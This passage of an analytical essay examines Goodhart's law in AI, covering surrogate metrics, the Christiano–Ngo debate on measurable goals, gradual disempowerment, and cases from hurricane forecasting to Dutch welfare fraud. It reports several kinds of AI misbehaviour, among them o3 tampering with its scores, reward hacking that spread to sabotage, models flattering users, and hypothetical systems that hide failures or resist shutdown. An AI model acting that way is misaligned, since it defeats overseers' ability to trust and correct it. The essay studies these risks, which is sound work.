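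### Learning surrogates from past experiments

With enough long experiments, a company can learn which early effects lead to which late effects. It treats each experiment as one data point, with the effect after two weeks on one axis and the effect after a year on the other, and fits a line. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted prefer this to learning from ordinary records, where early and late use may be correlated for other reasons, such as how much free time people have.

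The line can still be wrong because of chance. Suppose a company runs 100 experiments in which the change has no effect. In some of them, the treatment group will happen to contain more of the keenest users, so it will look better both early and late. The 100 points will then form a rising line, and the company will think it has found an excellent surrogate. One remedy is to split the users in each experiment randomly into two halves and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Chance differences in one half are independent of those in the other, so a line that remains reflects real effects.

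Hartog and colleagues also use past experiments as data. For a new experiment, their method finds the past ones whose effects followed the most similar path in the first few weeks, and fits the line only to those. In the DoorDash data, they used the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55. They prove that under certain assumptions their method has a lower error than comparable methods that predict the treatment and control groups' outcomes, and they report better results on the DoorDash experiments. They couldn't compare it with the full surrogate index because they had only averages for each experiment, not data on individual users.

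Few organisations have run enough long experiments to estimate how a surrogate relates to a long-run outcome. A surrogate with ten components needs at least ten experiments, and in practice many more. An employment service might complete only a few ten-year trials in a generation. The experiments also have to resemble the change being evaluated, since a relationship found in experiments with notifications may not hold for changes to a ranking.

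Once people use a surrogate to choose what to build, it can stop predicting the long-run outcome. One of the experts gave the example of a company whose users, if active after 7 days, are usually still active after 60. After finding this, the company could send everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day 7 would go up, but it would no longer be a good predictor of activity on day 60. The company would need new long experiments to discover this, and in the meantime its short ones would show success.

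### Asking people what they want

Longer experiments can show how a metric's early values differ from its later ones, but not how the later values differ from the goal. For that, an organisation needs different evidence, and the obvious way to get it is to ask people. A platform could ask a random sample of users each month whether they were glad of the time they spent on it, and compare a holdout group's answers with everyone else's. The employment service could ask former jobseekers whether their work pays enough, whether it suits them and whether they would choose the same programme again.

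Few people answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. A platform can partly make up for the missing answers by training a model to predict what people it didn't ask would say. But if it ranks posts by those predictions, it risks repeating what happened with OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings. Surveys are therefore safer as a check on the ranking than as its target.

Like every other early outcome, they also come too soon to show long-term results. At 25, the former shop assistant can tell the service whether she likes her warehouse job, but she can't yet know whether she will wish at 40 that she had trained as an electrician.

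## The argument that measurable goals will crowd out the rest

The employment service can ask the former shop assistant whether she likes her job, but nobody can yet measure whether her working life will turn out well. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who was then at OpenAI, thinks the difference between goals we can measure and goals we can't could shape the future of society. Part II of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019) is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Part I describes a future in which AI systems succeed in raising the numbers people chose for them, but people still lose control of the future.

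### Christiano's argument

Part I comes down to four premises:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure easily and soon. For other goals, people have to understand why an action would turn out well.
2. Machine learning widens this advantage, because it can try a huge number of strategies.
3. Companies, police forces and governments come to run on systems that pursue measurable goals, and those that refuse fall behind.
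4. People fix the metrics for a while, but the job eventually becomes too complex for human reasoning. They then leave it to automated trial and error, which also pursues something measurable.

Christiano concludes that human intentions will have less and less influence over the future. Most people may never agree that things have gone wrong.

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages, see which ones work and improve them within days. It can also build a model of Bob's behaviour and use it to search for whatever would win his vote. Now suppose Bob wants help deciding whether to vote for Alice. The answer depends on whether she would help create the kind of society he wants, so nobody could tell by next week whether the help was good. A chatbot trained on Bob's own ratings of the conversation might learn to leave him satisfied, which it could do by persuading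 him rather than helping him decide.

Christiano also contrasts improving reported life satisfaction with helping people live good lives, and reducing reported crime with preventing crime. Police can lower reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. Christiano expects that automated law enforcement would eventually rely on the second method, hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and giving people a false sense of security.

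Something similar has happened without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, describes CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and which affects officers' pay and promotion. At one point reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that actual crime was down about 40%. These figures come from a podcast and are rough. If they are right, and police recorded every crime at the start, police were later recording only about a third. Crime fell by either figure, so the metric had not lost all connection with the goal.

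In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano explained the fourth premise by comparing an AI system to an employee who cares only about the next performance review. If the employee fakes a week's results and the manager finds out later, the manager can start judging the work over a month instead. An employee who expects to be caught within the month will stop faking. Every observed failure can be fixed this way, so managers have no obvious reason to distrust the method. But it can't fix failures that take longer to appear than any review period used so far, or failures in which employees take control of the review.

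In Christiano's default picture, the result is undramatic, and humanity resembles a very rich person who keeps giving instructions but sees nothing come of them and can't find out who to hold responsible.

### Ngo's objections

In January 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo published a detailed criticism of Part I. He first took it to be about narrow tools, but withdrew that interpretation when Christiano explained that he meant systems with a detailed understanding of the world. Most of Ngo's objections don't depend on that interpretation.

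Some of Ngo's objections concern society. New technology usually does more good than harm, and people tend to restrict harmful uses, so Ngo wanted strong evidence that neither would hold this time. Google's search engine mainly optimises things that are easy to measure, yet it gives people much better access to information. Ngo also doubted that competition forces institutions to pursue metrics so ruthlessly. Voters barely look at most laws, the biggest technology companies have enough cash to survive some inefficiency, and governments can punish companies that cause serious harm. Economic growth depends largely on innovation, which is hard to measure. An automated economy might also be easier to monitor than today's, and if millions of systems pursued different simple goals, their effects might mostly cancel out.

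Christiano replied that these systems don't need to push in the same direction. Organisations with easily measured goals tend to be more successful, so they control a growing share of resources. Ngo countered that a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximises sustainable growth. But as Christiano pointed out, long-term survival is also easy to measure. A company can therefore plan far ahead and still neglect whatever doesn't affect its survival.

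Ngo's most important objection is that a narrow goal learned on short tasks probably wouldn't carry over to long ones. Developers can't easily train a model on tasks that each take a year, so they will probably teach it to reason well on short tasks, and it will then apply that reasoning to long ones. But reducing reported crime over the next ten minutes has very little in common with reducing it over ten years, so training on the first wouldn't produce a clear goal of doing the second. However, a model that has followed many different instructions on short tasks could carry over a general habit of following instructions. This habit has no strong bias towards measurable goals, because "Help Bob decide how to vote" is also an instruction.

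Ngo also saw a tension in the story. A system that could hide police failures from researchers for years would need very general reasoning abilities. People with such abilities can understand a vague request after a few examples, and he asked why the system couldn't do the same.

Finally, Ngo distinguished two kinds of measurement. *Training measurements* have to be cheap because training uses so many of them, but *deployment measurements*, which judge a system already in use, can be more expensive. The employment service might train its model on 190,000 six-month outcomes, then interview 500 former jobseekers after five years. A model that had learned to exploit the six-month record would not have been trained to fool the interviewers. Another participant in the discussion suggested that deployment measurements could be 1,000 to 10,000 times as expensive as training measurements. Ngo expected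 thousands of researchers to spend years studying the effects of the most powerful systems.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano accepted the distinction but expected the gap between the two kinds of measurement to be smaller. Developers want systems that do well after release, so they will try several training methods and keep those that score best on the later measurements. They can also use those measurements in training, and Christiano thought it realistic to collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans. They could also train a model to predict the later measurement and use its predictions as the score, much as an organisation does when it optimises a surrogate index.

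He added that if training already covers tasks lasting from a second to a month, the step to longer ones may not be very large. A month is about 2.6 million times as long as a second, while two years is only 24 times as long as a month.

Ngo answered that choosing between methods by their results after a year is slow and so exerts little optimisation pressure. That is correct when a developer compares ten methods and keeps the best one, but not when a developer trains a predictor of the one-year result and then optimises a model against that predictor for millions of rounds. A deployment measurement is therefore a good check only while developers keep it out of training, as with the checks on reward hacking discussed earlier.

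Christiano's deeper reply was that generalising to longer horizons is different from generalising from the measurable to the unmeasurable. He imagined a case he considered much easier than the real one, in which training uses people's evaluations after one week, developers check the results with evaluations after one year, and everyone really wants a good evaluation after 100 years. In reality, people can't define what they want that clearly. Even in the easier case, he saw a significant chance that the resulting systems would do well at one year but not indefinitely.

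Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about what a model would learn from being trained to follow instructions. It might learn to do what people ask, or to do whatever they would rate highly. The two habits lead to the same behaviour unless people misjudge the result, in which case the second scores higher. Ngo thought the first would form more naturally, because a model sees instructions throughout training but can't fool people early on and may not even have a concept of ratings. Christiano replied that models were already responding to quirks in how people rated them. He also worried that developers couldn't tell which habit a model had learned, since both would look good for as long as anyone could check.

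Still, Christiano thought success was more likely than failure, and said his essay described what happens if people fail. He thought his story was quite likely unrealistic in many ways. He put the chance that models learn the intended habit, if people really try, at no less than 25% or 50% when arguing with pessimists and no more than 50% or 75% when arguing with optimists. In the interview with Filan, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation, which accounts for the chance that alignment goes well.

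### Dantzig's diet and two other objections

A forum user called Grue_Slinky had raised three different objections in December 2019. The first was that, historically, people have usually tried a new method on everything, noticed where it gave silly answers and stopped using it there. Grue_Slinky's example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to problems made up of linear constraints. Dantzig later used it to plan his diet, and told his wife he would eat whatever the computer chose. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list, and the next plan had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

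Dantzig's diets illustrate extremal Goodhart and show how easily people can correct it when a computer only makes recommendations. Nobody had to follow the recommendation to drink 500 gallons of vinegar. One reader replied that a system which acts by itself can do damage before anyone sees the plan. A false sense of security is also much harder to notice than an absurd diet. Another reader thought that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for most of the economy, perhaps over 90%, and there is no precedent for that.

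Grue_Slinky's second objection was that machine learning was already widely used by the end of the 2010s, with no particular sign of the problem. This objection has held up less well. Developers have since found language models that flatter users because users reward it, and models that tamper with their own scoring. But people noticed these problems, and OpenAI soon withdrew an update that made its model flatter users.

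The third objection was that machine learning has other weaknesses, and it isn't clear why this one should matter most. Machine learning also needs a great deal of data and is poor at learning causes. A country's GDP is easy to measure, but there are at most a few hundred yearly figures to learn from. One reader answered that deep learning would probably overcome the other limits, and that the difficulty of learning what people mean rather than what they measure was the most likely to remain, but that is only a guess. Several of the failures that look like evidence for Christiano are partly failures of data or causal reasoning. For example, the employment service could measure people's earnings at forty but lacks the records.

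### How a bad metric could become permanent

Part I would be less worrying if people could reverse course once they noticed the problem. Clarke lists five reasons why they might not:

- *Short-term incentives*: each organisation gains by using the system, even if all of them would be better off without it.
- *Regulatory capture*: the people who profit from the system influence the rules.
- *Ambiguity*: every available metric is improving, so those who think something is wrong have little evidence to point to.
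- *Dependency*: society can't function without the system, and people have lost the skills to replace it.
- *Opposition*: the systems themselves resist correction, because switching them off would lower their scores.

Clarke looks for precedents in history. Early farming may have made people less healthy than foraging, though researchers disagree about some of the evidence. But farming communities grew larger and displaced foragers, and after some generations farmers could no longer feed themselves by foraging. In New Zealand, individual Māori tribes gained by selling land to the British for guns and tools, and tribes with guns devastated those without. As a group, the Māori lost much of their control over the country's future. But the British had their own aims, so this example may fit Part II, on influence-seeking systems, better than Part I.

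Clarke relies on the last two reasons to explain why the change would be permanent rather than just slow to reverse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on Clarke's post that these two also seemed the most important to him. A critic objected that none of the five would plausibly lead to a permanent catastrophe unless the AI systems sought power. The critic gave the example of YouTube, whose recommender at first maximised clicks. The company later changed it to learn from people's feedback, without having to shut it down.

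Dependency is the more plausible route if the systems don't resist. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls it "capability debt" when an organisation keeps up its visible output by weakening the skills, reviews and apprenticeships that reliable work depends on. The employment service might stop training caseworkers because the model handles most cases well. Ten years later it would have nobody who could recognise that 0.12 is a bad guide to an electrician's career. It could still pay to train new caseworkers, so the damage would be serious but reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

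It is also unclear how bad the outcome would be. Clarke's possibilities range from slow extinction to a world better than today's, in which people live well but determine only a small part of what happens. Christiano sees a loss even in the better outcome because he cares about people's share of influence over the very long term, not only their wealth.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the third premise more fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

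In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have been about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies therefore earn most of their money from consumers, who can pay because companies need their work. If AI replaces that work, profit may no longer depend much on what people want. This would be a form of causal Goodhart, since profit has been a useful proxy for people's welfare partly because people earn wages and spend them on what they want.

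Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. Workers are better off because their total income rises from 60 to 100, but the income going elsewhere rises from 40 to 900. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

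States might change in a similar way. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate and listen to them. Governments funded by oil revenue have less reason to do so, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a government funded by taxes from AI companies. Such a government would also need fewer human soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

The argument matters for the dispute between Ngo and Christiano because it holds even if every model follows its instructions faithfully. A company's model can do exactly what the company asks, and the company may ask for profit. Ngo's hope about instructions would then address the second premise but not the third.

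One critic replied that if each AI system does what its user wants, the loss of control won't be an existential problem, because people would ask their AI advisers where a policy was leading and the advisers would warn them in time. One response was that companies and governments, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems, and that these institutions serve people less faithfully than they seem to. Others suggest that everyone could own shares in AI companies, or that the state could tax the companies and distribute the money. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a follow-up paper, argues that each such remedy shifts the burden to another part of society. If people live on state payments, for example, they depend entirely on the state's goodwill just when the state needs them least.

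Each remedy does have the weakness described in that reply, but several of them might still work together. Pensioners depend on the state and do little paid work, yet they keep their influence because they vote. It is unclear whether voting would still protect people if almost nobody worked.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of this kind include only feedback that makes the problem worse. These accounts describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although past technologies have provoked movements, counter-movements and sudden changes in policy. This is a fair criticism of the emphasis, but Christiano does expect popular demands for reform. He thinks they will be badly directed, and that countries which slow down will fall behind. Jedlička doesn't promise a peaceful correction either, since he thinks the expectation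 of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise has strong support from the American job-training targets and the platforms' short experiments. But quick measurements are sometimes good guides to long-run goals, as the surrogate index was in Riverside. If surrogates regularly ranked programmes in the same order as trials lasting decades, the premise would matter much less for goals that someone can eventually measure. It would still hold for Bob's question about Alice, because no later measurement settles what kind of society he should want.

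The evidence for the second premise is mixed. In March 2025 METR, the group that caught OpenAI's o3 tampering with its scores, estimated the length of the software tasks that AI agents could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so Ngo was right that models would manage much longer tasks. But the estimate doesn't show whether the models carried over skills from short tasks or trained on longer ones. It also provides little evidence about goals that nobody can score, because a computer can score most of the software tasks automatically.

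The tampering gives some support to each side. On most software tasks, o3 did the work it was asked to do, but it cheated far more often on research tasks where it could see the whole scoring function. It did this even though it could tell METR that users wouldn't want it to. Christiano worried about this gap between understanding an instruction and following it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested more directly how such habits spread. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users, which the training had not rewarded. Ordinary safety training on short, easily checked chats made it behave well in similar chats, but some of the bad behaviour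 remained when it worked as an agent. The bad habits spread much less when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The experiment was designed to produce cheating, so it doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, but it does suggest that developers' choices affect what a model learns from a score.

The second premise would be weaker if models improved as quickly at work that only slow expert review can judge as at work a computer can score. It would also be weaker if a series of costly reviews, whose results were not used to train or choose models, found no gap between how well systems scored and how well they served people.

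There is less evidence for the third premise. Competition pushes organisations towards AI, and *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* notes that managers already use AI to justify smaller staffs, though this doesn't prove that it has replaced workers one for one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that human workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous systems. If such teams win because they are more efficient, and the people in them adopt values from the AI that they wouldn't otherwise hold, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be in charge. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that institutions will come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and remove it, but it reaches this prediction by reasoning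 and doesn't present measurements of institutions that have done so.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measurements that could test this premise, including labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much democratic processes still influence outcomes. A falling labour share alone wouldn't prove much, since people could keep control through ownership and votes. The premise would look wrong if organisations that kept people in charge of their hard-to-measure goals did as well as their competitors over many years, or if governments repeatedly restricted profitable systems without their countries falling behind.

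The fourth premise is mostly conjecture. So far, people have understood the failures they discovered. Job-training agencies kept finding ways around each repair, which resembles Christiano's prediction, but officials and economists could still work out what the agencies were doing. The premise is hard to test by waiting, because Christiano expects every observed failure to be fixable until one comes that people can't observe or reverse. Successful repairs are therefore at most weak evidence against him.

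In a better test, researchers could build automated organisations of increasing complexity, hide in some of them a metric that no longer tracks its goal, and ask people with AI assistants to find it. The assistants would need different training from the systems they inspect, so that they don't share blind spots. If people found the faulty metrics as reliably in the most complex organisations as in the simplest, that would be good evidence against the fourth premise. If they found fewer as complexity increased, while becoming more confident that nothing was wrong, Christiano's story would be considerably more plausible.

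## Does Goodhart's law defeat the claim that AI will solve societal problems?

Christiano worries about a distant economy that runs on AI. Optimists usually mean nearer, more specific benefits, such as cures for diseases. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made one of the most detailed cases for such benefits. He has a commercial interest in the idea, but he is fairly open about which of his predictions he doubts.

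### What the optimists claim

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes AI that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work by itself for weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that it could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast as people do now, giving biology 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years of the AI's arrival. He expects the end of most cancers and perhaps a lifespan of 150 years.

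Amodei reasons that a few tools, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers often invent these tools, many of which could have been invented sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He concludes that biology is short of talented researchers, and that AI could supply them.

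Besides predicting a recorded outcome, such an AI would design experiments, run them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent new ways to measure things. Amodei stresses that he is not talking about AI "as merely a tool to analyze data".

Amodei is less confident about economic growth, because it depends on human institutions, some of them weak or corrupt. "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match the 10% a year that several East Asian economies once achieved, and new technology might add another 10%. At 20% a year, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from roughly $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years. He calls this a dream scenario. He also sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favour peace and democracy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the risks of AI, he still expects "a hugely better world" if people overcome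 those risks, and he thinks they have good odds of doing so.

His predictions combine three claims that could be true or false separately:

- *Solutions*: AI will produce things that could solve a problem, such as a vaccine or a better forecast.
- *Choices*: AI will choose policies well, for instance when it decides who gets a place on a programme.
- *Long-run benefit*: society will be better off decades from now.

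A vaccine can work without reaching the people who need it, and a government could make many sensible decisions without creating a society people want to live in.

One of Amodei's boldest predictions, about extending human life, depends on getting around Goodhart's law. It takes decades to find out whether a drug extends life, so researchers would need a *biomarker*, a measurable sign of how far someone has aged. Amodei guesses that the most important requirement may be biomarkers that are "non-Goodhart-able". If AI screened a million compounds against an ordinary biomarker, it might find drugs that improve the biomarker but shorten lives, much as the heart-rhythm drugs suppressed extra beats but raised the death rate.

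### The objection as an argument

Someone who rejects the optimists' claims because of Goodhart's law needs an argument like this one:

1. AI systems get better at a task by raising a metric, which people derive from recorded outcomes or ratings.
2. For most societal problems, the metric differs from the goal.
3. AI raises the metric so hard that the goal ends up lower than it would under human decisions.
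4. People don't notice this in time to correct it.

Therefore, using AI on most societal problems will leave people worse off.

If all four premises are true of a problem, the conclusion follows for that problem. The second premise proves little by itself, because almost every metric differs from its goal, and choosing the option with the highest score is often still the best bet. A weaker version of the third premise, that the goal rises less than the metric, is much easier to establish, but it only implies that AI will help less than its scores suggest.

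The objection applies more directly to AI that makes choices than to AI that helps find solutions. If researchers use a bad metric to develop a vaccine, the vaccine still has to pass a trial before doctors give it to the public. But a tool that allocates places on a programme affects people from the first day an agency uses it.

### Hurricanes, where the record is close to the goal

Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from recorded outcomes. Its training data included the observed paths and strengths of nearly 5,000 past storms, along with almost 20 terabytes of atmospheric data. According to *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the previous rate of progress, that improvement would have taken about a decade.

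The model has also done well on new storms. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that, in the 2026 season up to September 6, it predicted storms' paths better than any other publicly available model. Its five-day path forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters can see the model's output before they decide. It predicted storm strength about as well as the center did.

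Few of the usual problems arise in weather forecasting. A forecast doesn't change a storm's course, and forecasters find out where the storm went whatever they predicted. They aren't trying to move the storm, so a correlation that isn't causal can still be useful. They can also measure the error in a five-day forecast after only five days.

But there is still a small discrepancy. People want forecasts so that they can leave in time and avoid leaving for nothing, and a forecast that doesn't keep changing helps them do that. Lowry says the center's forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for consistency. The table shows two invented series of forecasts, with the distance between the predicted and actual landfall.

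| Days before landfall | Jumpy forecast | Steady forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 km too far east | 120 km too far east |
| 4 | 80 km too far west | 100 km too far east |
| 3 | 80 km too far east | 70 km too far east |
| 2 | 40 km too far west | 40 km too far east |
| 1 | Correct | Correct |
| Average error | 56 km | 66 km |

The jumpy forecast has the smaller average error, but its predicted landfall moves 480 km in total, compared with 120 km for the steady one. A town on that coast might prepare, stand down and then prepare again.

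Something similar happened with Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026. Google DeepMind's model had by far the lowest track errors, but at first its forecasts jumped around while the official ones moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast got the track right sooner.

Harder optimisation would shrink this discrepancy. A model with no track error at any lead time would also be perfectly consistent, so the forecast with the highest possible score is also the best one for the public. A perfect score on six-month employment need not be the best outcome, because it could mean that everyone works in a warehouse.

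Hurricane forecasting is therefore a strong example of AI producing a solution, but it's harder to say how much it helps people, partly because officials still decide whom to evacuate. Google DeepMind reports that its model helped the center warn Jamaica in advance about Hurricane Melissa in 2025, but doesn't estimate how many lives the warning saved.

### Programming, where the record is a step towards the goal

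A software company wants programs that people find useful, and writing code is a step towards that goal. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found one reason for such a gap. They studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output. With AI agents, which do longer tasks on their own, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before the company uses it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

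Some invented numbers show how a bottleneck could produce the figures that MIT Sloan reports.

| Changes per week | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 100 | 280 |
| Reviewers have time to check | 130 | 130 |
| Released | 100 | 130 |

If the AI's changes also took 30% longer to check, reviewers would get through only 100 a week and the whole gain would disappear.

Before AI, the amount of code was a good proxy for the amount of software, because writing code was the slowest step. When AI removed that limit, the amount of code grew much faster than the number of releases. This resembles extremal Goodhart, but it supports only the weaker version of the third premise. Releases still rose by 30%, so the company is better off, though by much less than one would expect from its coding statistics. The company would do damage only if it started to reward programmers for the amount of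 code, since they would then have a reason to submit more than the reviewers could handle.

The download figures are hard to interpret. People have limited time for new software, so releases may be increasing faster than anyone can use them. But downloads are also a proxy for usefulness, and a scheduling tool that a hospital writes for its own nurses might be very useful without ever appearing in the figures.

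These results are consistent with Amodei's theory. He expects other factors, such as the speed of experiments, to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. For example, a company could have AI review the code as well as write it. Releases would then rise further, but the company would lose the check provided by human reviewers, who were not trained in the same way as the system that wrote the code.

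### Mathematics, where people disagree about the goal

By September 2026, language models could solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. A result whose proof a computer has checked is about as certain as anything can be, so if the goal is to find out which statements are true, the metric and the goal are the same.

Many mathematicians want understanding more than solutions. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declare that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They explain that the solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills.

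The medallists are describing a form of causal Goodhart:

new understanding (goal) → solved problem (metric)

People usually had to understand something new before they could solve a famous problem. AI can now solve one without anyone gaining that understanding, much as the employment service could pay employers to keep everyone until month six. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground", though they accept that AI could also speed up real understanding. Their declaration includes no measurement of how well mathematicians understand their subject, so the harm is a prediction.

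Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that people learn from trying to solve problems. When he was about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand the topic in class. But in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that mathematicians want different things. Some care mainly about understanding and solve problems to get it, while others want to understand so that they can solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the second group, or himself, that their attitude is wrong.

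This disagreement affects whether AI has made mathematics better. Suppose that problem-solving and understanding each start at 10 on some scale, and that AI raises the first to 30 while the second falls to 6. If a mathematician gives problem-solving a weight of w and understanding a weight of 1 − w, the overall value changes from 10 to

30w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 24w

That is an improvement if w is more than one-sixth. Two mathematicians could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether things had improved, because they might choose different values of w.

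Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, questions what the medallists mean by understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to understand fully. This is a fair point about individuals, but mathematicians wrote those pages, so somebody once understood each part. That may not be true of a long machine proof.

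At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Terence Tao argued that mathematics needed to ask philosophical questions about its goals and values (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). Similar questions arise in social policy, where people disagree about how far prisons should punish or rehabilitate, and whether schools should mainly prepare pupils for work. Better forecasts of rearrests or wages can't resolve these disagreements, but a system that optimises either measure will in effect favour one side.

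### Welfare fraud in the Netherlands

In 2013 the Netherlands began using a predictive algorithm to detect welfare fraud. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, report that it led to false accusations against 30,000 parents and to debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many decisions relied on incorrect data, but the parents had no way to get the decisions changed. The prime minister and the entire cabinet resigned in the scandal that followed.

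An accurate model can still wrongly flag many innocent people, because fraud is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of 500,000 families commit fraud, and that a model flags 80% of the fraudulent families and 4% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Families who commit fraud | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest families | 19,800 | 475,200 |

The model is right about 95.8% of families, yet 83% of those it flags are honest. A rule that flagged nobody would be 99% accurate, so accuracy is a poor metric here. Most of the 19,800 honest families flagged will lose little if officials treat a flag as a reason to read the file, but officials may ruin them by demanding the money back at once.

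The Dutch case fits the objection well. The system's output didn't match the goal of finding real fraud, it harmed people on a large scale, and nobody corrected it until after the harm had occurred. But the figure of 30,000 doesn't show how many parents officials would have falsely accused without the algorithm, or how much of the harm came from bad predictions rather than harsh repayment rules.

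### The case against predicting people

Wang and colleagues use the Dutch case in a broader argument. They define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and to make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight closely. The table lists four of them.

| System | What the user wants to know | What the system predicts |
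|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is at risk of maltreatment | A placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years |
| HireVue | Whether an applicant will do the job well | Success after joining a firm |
| Upstart | Whether a borrower is creditworthy | Repayment or future salary |
| Velogica | The risk of insuring someone's life | Death, or the customer giving up the policy |

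The discrepancy is largest in the first row. Officials decide on foster placements, so a placement, like an arrest, depends partly on where they look. Velogica's predictions are much closer to the goal, since an insurer wants to know when its customers are likely to die.

A mismatch between the goal and the predicted outcome is only one of seven flaws on their list. Others include people who adapt to the system, decisions that change the outcome, and training data that don't match the place where an agency uses the model. In some American jurisdictions, for example, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the data behind a widely used bail score, so the score's cut-offs put too many people in jail.

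Some outcomes are also hard to predict. Epic, a large health technology company, released a tool in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study measured its AUC at 0.63.

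Wang and colleagues' evidence for strategic behaviour is weaker. Under a proposed score, kidneys would have gone to the patients expected to gain the most years of life from a transplant. Wang and colleagues argue that patients would then have had less reason to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get a transplant. The incentive exists in theory, but few people would risk years of serious illness for a better place in the queue.

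Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms", since developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They want people to treat every such system as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. Putting the burden of proof on developers seems reasonable, because a company can run a trial much more easily than an accused parent can. But the researchers chose the eight systems for their impact, so the flaws may be less serious elsewhere. Finding a flaw in a system also doesn't establish that officials would do better without it.

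Their argument covers only decisions about individuals, so even if it is entirely right, it doesn't apply to hurricane forecasts, vaccines or proofs. All four authors later contributed to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which is about moving from predicting outcomes to studying the effects of interventions. This suggests they see some future for statistical tools in public policy.

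### Metrics inside the models

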